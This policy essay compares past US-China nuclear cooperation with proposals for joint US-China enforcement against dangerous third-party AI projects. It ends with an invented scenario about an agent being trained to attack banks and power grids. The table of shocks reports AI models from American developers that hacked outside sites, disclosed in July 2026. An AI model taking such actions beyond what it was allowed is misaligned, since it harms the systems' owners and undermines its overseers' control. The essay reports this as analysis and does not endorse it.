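The Cox Report scandal hit two kinds of US cooperation with China at once, which allows an unusually good comparison. The laboratory exchange ended, but the civil nuclear agreement, which had come into use less than a year before the report, survived. This was partly because the agreement had a firmer legal basis. Congress had already set its conditions and let the review period lapse, so opponents needed a new law to stop it, while the exchange could be ended just by cancelling visits. Meetings between bomb designers were also an easier target than the sale of power stations, and reactor makers could promise jobs in particular states.

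Involving Congress takes time, however. Legislators held up the best-protected agreement for 13 years. The Iran deal avoided most of that delay, but the United States left it less than three years after negotiators concluded it. Nunn–Lugar was both fast and durable because Congress wanted the programme from the start and funded it.

The kind of supporter mattered more than the number. The 42 senators who backed Obama's nuclear deal with Iran were enough to save it in 2015, but all were in the Democratic caucus and could not protect it once a Republican was president. Nunn–Lugar had founders in both parties and lasted through four presidents. The laboratory exchange depended on officials such as Charles Curtis, its main supporter in the Energy Department, who left in 1997. The members of Congress who asked for AI talks in 2026 were almost all Democrats, which looks more like the support for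 the Iran deal than for Nunn–Lugar.

A programme is also better protected when its supporters can point to its benefits, as Lugar could with destroyed missiles and Westinghouse with jobs. The laboratory visits taught Americans about the rock and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped them estimate the power of its bombs, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. But supporters could not easily use this benefit to defend the visits in public. Joint enforcement against AI projects would have the same weakness, because its successes would often be secret.

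A spy scandal is the most worrying danger for a partnership with China because it can happen without a change of government. Both countries will keep spying on each other, and some operation will be exposed during almost any long agreement. In 1999, it did not matter much whether the exchange had caused the leak. The scandal also had lasting effects in China, where wounded pride kept the weapons laboratories closed to Americans after the White House had become friendlier.

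A change of president was decisive only in the Iran case. George W. Bush kept the reactor agreement and Nunn–Lugar, both of which he inherited, even though fellow Republicans had attacked Clinton over China. He also tried to revive the laboratory exchange, but his own officials blocked it over a single word. This is close to involuntary defection, except that the government failed to resume cooperation its leaders wanted, rather than failing to maintain it.

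### How far these cases apply to AI

Five cases can't establish a rule, and these are not a fair sample. The laboratory exchange and the Iran deal are famous because they ended badly, and Nunn–Lugar because it went well. Deals that leaders dropped before proposing them leave few records, so cases of blocking are almost certainly missing. Choosing different cases would also change the impression they give. For example, in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to remove Syria's chemical weapons, three months after the old Nunn–Lugar agreement expired. Chinese and Russian warships helped escort the cargo, and an American ship destroyed the most dangerous chemicals. The rivals did this within a year, with Syria's forced consent and despite bitter politics in Washington over Syria.

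Three of the cases involved no pressure on a third party. The American and Chinese laboratories worked on China's own material, the reactor deal was commercial, and Nunn–Lugar paid Russia to secure Russian weapons. None of the three is evidence of whether the American public would accept using force jointly with Beijing, and the Korean discussions of 2017 never reached that stage.

The largest difference between nuclear cooperation and AI enforcement is the technology. Governments own nearly all nuclear weapons material, production is slow, and inspectors have had decades to work out how to count it. Private companies build most advanced AI, sell it across the world and replace it within months. Westinghouse wanted the nuclear agreement because it opened a market, while enforcement against AI projects would often close markets. The agreement could wait 13 years because China's demand for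 reactors was still growing when Congress allowed it to take effect. A warning about a training run that finishes in six weeks would be out of date long before Congress held its first hearing.

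## Proposals for an agreement that could survive domestic opposition

Washington and Beijing would have so little time to act on a warning that they would have to settle most of their domestic arguments before anyone found a target. Researchers and former officials have suggested several ways to do this, but most of their proposals concern American and Chinese models, and few discuss projects that neither country runs.

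### Parallel action without a pact

The most modest proposal requires no promises from either government. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the dangers of AI for its own security, whatever the other does, and officials meet to exchange warnings and testing methods. This approach needs no Senate vote, and nobody can accuse a Chinese leader of making concessions. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, would even share some techniques with an adversary, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

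The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Thousands of warheads were taken out of service without a Senate vote. But neither side could inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its cuts.

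Sheehan does not discuss third-party projects, but his approach could cover some of them if each government policed the outsiders who depend on it for chips, cloud computing or models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes one way to do this, in which auditors would test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and bioweapons and for the risk of losing control of them. American cloud companies and model-sharing sites could then host foreign open models only if they had passed, and China might copy the scheme. This would affect developers anywhere who wanted customers, but not an army laboratory or a gang that already had its chips and kept its model to itself.

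Parallel action also annoys companies when the two governments move at different speeds. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says that Washington's unpublished system for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open-weight models. American developers could fairly ask why their government is stricter with them than with their Chinese rivals.

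### A narrow start

Another proposal is to start with dangers that nobody in either capital defends. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July Brookings essay, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for a permanent exchange between technical officials on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and faulty models that could damage power or water systems. They would keep export controls, China's open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. American hawks could then support the talks without giving up anything on chips.

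Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is such a hawk. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he also calls for talks that cover only safety, but he wants them to lead eventually to binding limits. He thinks Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, so he would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation, when the two sides should not yet aim even at shared norms. They also think the industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for too much in suggesting agreement on red lines, including for the use of AI by third parties and non-state groups. In their Brookings essay, they would therefore postpone the item closest to joint enforcement.

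*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes signing any limits. It points to the 1922 Washington treaty on battleships, which Japan renounced in 1934 after the other navies had spent years planning around it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built a huge programme. These are good reasons to distrust limits that nobody can check, but both treaties restrained the signatories' own weapons. A promise to help stop a criminal gang restrains neither country's laboratories, so a country would gain much less by cheating, and its partner would lose the intelligence it had already handed over.

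Some Chinese opinion also favours starting small. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quotes a scholar who calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared. Before the September talks, Chinese state television made it a condition that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition. A gang with a stolen model would clearly count as a security threat, but a successful foreign company's laboratory might look to Beijing like a competitor that Washington wanted to remove.

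Narrow cooperation may stay narrow, as the exchange between the nuclear weapons laboratories did. The United States also has little to offer China in return for wider cooperation. Sheehan, McGuire and the Brookings essay all oppose relaxing chip controls in exchange for safety promises, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published the same advice before the May summit. That position would please Congress, but China would then have to join mainly because it feared the same danger as the United States.

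### Keeping the partnership secret

Secrecy would spare both leaders a public fight, and the United States and China have used it successfully once. On the last night of his visit to Washington in early 1979, Deng Xiaoping agreed with the CIA's director to build stations in western China that would monitor Soviet missile tests. According to NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022), American transport planes delivered the equipment to Beijing, and about two dozen American technicians trained the Chinese operators. The CIA's director inspected the stations in disguise in late 1980.

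The press exposed the stations in June 1981, while the US Secretary of State was in Beijing. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981) reported that officials feared the news would embarrass Chinese leaders and endanger further cooperation. American officials soon admitted the stations existed, as Time reported, yet the partnership lasted about a decade.

The US–China listening-station programme probably survived the leak because both governments regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy and because the stations only listened. Some senators also knew of the plan, since Deng had confirmed it in April 1979 to a visiting group that included Joe Biden. An AI partnership would lack an enemy that both publics already feared, and its more aggressive actions would go well beyond listening. War on the Rocks (2019) cites a study by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke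 of 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. More than 60 percent failed, and most did not stay secret. Sabotaging a data centre is a smaller job than overthrowing a government, so the odds might be better.

Secrecy doesn't free a president from Congress either. *Secret but Constrained* (Smith 2019) found that during the Cold War, presidents were significantly less likely to start covert operations when the other party controlled at least part of Congress. After reforms in 1975 gave the minority party better information, the constraint depended less on which party controlled Congress. Trump will face a Democratic Congress from January.

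Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that secrecy can make a promise to a rival more believable, because a leader who faces strong opposition at home gives the rival the power to cause a scandal by revealing the promise. Nixon took this risk with Chinese leaders in 1972, as Israeli officials did with the Palestine Liberation Organization before the Oslo agreement of 1993. In an AI partnership, Beijing could badly damage an American president by publishing a secret promise, but Washington would find it harder to hurt Xi, whose censors control most of what the Chinese public reads. A secret promise from Xi would therefore reassure Washington less than an American one would reassure Beijing.

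### A UN resolution or a wider coalition

Beijing could avoid the appearance of a G2 if other countries first asked the two powers to act. One model is Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. It obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The George W. Bush administration proposed it despite being skeptical of the UN, and China voted for it after Washington dropped a passage on intercepting shipments.

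An AI version of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 would suit the protocol that Bessent described in May. It would require each government to deal with gangs on its own territory, and it need not limit any American company. Enforcement would be its weak point, as many governments have still not fully carried out the original.

Permission to use force would be much harder to get. In 2011 China abstained on a resolution that allowed military action to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow the government, and Chinese diplomats have treated the episode as a warning ever since.

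A 2025 essay in the South China Morning Post proposed a treaty whose limits would apply only when AI models came close to threatening the whole world. A global network of safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe. The condition should make the treaty easier to sign, because no company would lose anything at signing. But it would only delay the domestic fight until somebody had to declare the condition met, and Congress would then learn that Chinese experts had a say over an American model. Trump is also unlikely to accept the treaty, since he rejected global rules in Shenzhen in November. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the two-country talks separate from wider bodies, including China's WAICO and a US-led coalition that leaders discussed at the G7.

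A wider group does have one legal advantage, since a spending ban copied from the Wolf Amendment might not cover it.

### Bringing in legislators early

By 1985 the Senate had failed to approve three nuclear arms agreements signed in the 1970s. That January the Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, persuaded the Senate to create the Arms Control Observer Group, whose members would join American delegations at talks with the Soviet Union. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), from Dole's office, names five senators from each party, ranging from the conservative Barry Goldwater to the liberal Edward Kennedy. The observers could question the negotiators in private and meet Soviet delegates informally.

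The Senate Arms Control Observer Group may have helped two treaties pass, but both parties wanted arms control in those years, so the treaties might have passed without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* reports that all the original members voted for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which passed 93–5. Every member of the group also voted for the START treaty, which passed 93–6 in 1992. An insider's account of the missile talks in the Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes negotiators working with a core of interested senators throughout. Interest in Congress rose near the end, partly because 1988 was an election year and Republicans wanted a treaty to show that military strength had brought peace.

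Similar access had a different effect under Obama. The group, renamed the National Security Working Group in 1999, received briefings on New START, and its leading Republican, Jon Kyl, used them to find weaknesses in the treaty and attack it in front of colleagues. Only 13 Republicans voted for the treaty, four of them members of the group. Early access therefore helps a deal if the members want one, but if they don't, it helps them argue against it.

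An AI group would need sceptics who could be persuaded and whose approval would carry weight. Lankford, who supported the talks in May, and Kim, who wanted details first, fit that description. The group should also include House members, which the 1985 group did not, and members of the committees that write spending bills, since a rider on one of those bills is the easiest way to stop the work. Members would need access to the evidence about third parties, and intelligence agencies might resist giving it to them almost as strongly as they would resist sharing it with Beijing.

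China would need something similar among its ministries. Asia Society lists eight government and military bodies with a stake in advanced AI, including the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces, and finds that none has clear authority to judge its risks. If Beijing sent only diplomats and trade officials, the security organs would first see the deal when ordered to carry it out, which would be about as damaging as surprising the Senate.

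### Selling it as a win

Leaders can also defend a deal by describing it as part of the competition. Bessent did this after Shenzhen when he praised the human-control pledge and the American technological lead in the same interview. AsiaOne quoted him as saying that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". A US president could say that joint enforcement protects both countries' lead by stopping others from catching up, while Xi could call it help for a poorer country that had asked for it.

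However, people in each country can also hear what the other country's leaders say. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The secrecy let Kennedy claim a clear win, but it made Nikita Khrushchev look as if he had simply retreated, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him two years later. Washington made a similar mistake in 1999 when it published the trade concessions that Zhu Rongji had offered. Leaders are safest claiming gains that don't imply the other side lost, such as fewer cyberattacks on their own country's banks.

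### Whether an accident would remove the barriers

Many people who doubt that any of these designs would work expect a disaster to bring about an agreement. In the best historical case, which McGuire describes, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. A frightening AI accident would make voters demand action and make the harm from failing to agree obvious. It might also persuade Trump's supporters that the danger is real, and persuade the Party that a rogue system threatens its own rule.

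McGuire nevertheless rejects waiting for an accident, which he calls a gamble on a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's mind. People might also blame the wrong country, and the aftermath of four earlier shocks seems to have depended on who was blamed.

| Shock | Whom people blamed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Each superpower blamed the other, but both had come close to war | The 1963 hotline and test ban |
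| Attacks on the US, 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | China backed the US in the Security Council and began talks on terrorism |
| Covid-19, 2020 | China, according to Trump; the US Army, according to a Chinese spokesman's hint | Accusations, and Trump's announcement that the US would leave the World Health Organization |
| AI models that hacked outside sites, disclosed in July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers | The incident channel, but also Chinese demands that Washington investigate its own companies |

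The 2001 case is the most encouraging for joint enforcement because the culprit was a third party. Covid-19 is the most worrying because it killed people in both countries, giving both strong reason to cooperate, yet Americans' opinion of China fell sharply after the first outbreak there. An accident with a Chinese model would probably have a similar effect in the United States, and one with an American model would support the Chinese argument that American laboratories are reckless. The July incidents did comparatively little harm, so they are weak evidence of how either government would respond to an incident that killed people.

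Even the Cuban missile crisis did not produce joint US–Soviet enforcement. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China also denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve a few countries' nuclear monopoly. A third country facing American and Chinese inspectors could use the same argument against Beijing.

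Establishing who is to blame for an accident takes time, and AI makes it harder. A scholar quoted in *AI Safety in China* warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues) reports that officials acting out a crisis found they needed other countries' help, but that negotiations moved too slowly to provide it. An accident might therefore create support for a partnership before governments have had time to design one. They could prepare by drafting the agreement in advance and deciding how to investigate an accident together, so that they have some shared facts before the accusations begin.

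### One month with a dangerous project

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 American analysts conclude that a company in a third country is training an AI agent to autonomously break into banks and power networks. The country is a WAICO member on good terms with both the United States and China. The company's owner has friends in the government and has offered the agent to criminal groups. He started with a Chinese open-weight model and is using about 5,000 smuggled American chips. The training run will finish in five weeks. The scenario is invented, but the laws that apply to it are real.

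In the first week, the president can send Beijing a warning as ordinary diplomacy. The dispute in Washington is over what to include. The agencies that intercepted the owner's messages don't want China to know they can do so, so the White House probably sends the location and the building's power use but leaves out the messages. Agencies must also report significant intelligence activities to the congressional intelligence committees, generally within 14 days of deciding that an activity qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Beijing could therefore learn of the project before most committee members do, which may be legal but would be hard to defend at a hearing.

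Chinese officials have no such deadline, but they would struggle to decide who should answer. The foreign ministry would ask the security ministry whether the claim is true. The security ministry would want its own evidence and would wonder why Washington was suddenly interested in a customer of Chinese software. Beijing would also see that the model was originally Chinese and that the Americans might be preparing to blame China. An answer within ten days would be quick unless Xi took a personal interest.

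In the second week, the two ambassadors visit the host government separately. The Chinese ambassador can offer more and withdraw more, and no law in either country prevents this. If the host seizes the servers, the matter ends and hardly anyone in either country hears of it. But the host might instead promise an inquiry, which the owner's friends then stall.

Treasury could impose sanctions in the third week under the national emergency on foreign cyberattacks, which presidents have renewed every year since 2015. This would make the case public, and members of Congress would ask how long the White House had known and why Beijing heard first. Supporters of chip tracking would point to the smuggled chips and others to the Chinese model, strengthening both campaigns against trade with China. Beijing would not join the sanctions, but it could quietly tell Chinese firms to stop supplying the site.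 Washington could not easily credit China for this without embarrassing it in front of the other WAICO members.

By the fourth week, sabotage is the main remaining option short of force. The president must sign a written finding no later than 48 hours after approving the operation, and the finding must disclose any significant role for outside parties, including Chinese officers. The president may at first notify only eight congressional leaders from both parties. They cannot veto the operation, but they can object, and they will have a say in next year's funding.

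The easiest option for both governments would be to leave China out of the operation and ask only that it not warn the host. Xi could agree without signing anything, China's security ministry would not have to reveal its methods, and the finding could omit any mention of China. This is close to the minimum in MIRI's draft. It would also give each leader a secret that could hurt the other if it came out.

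If the sabotage failed, the run would be about a week from finishing. A president could order a strike and report it to Congress within 48 hours, but Xi would then have to explain to the host and the rest of WAICO when he first heard about the building.
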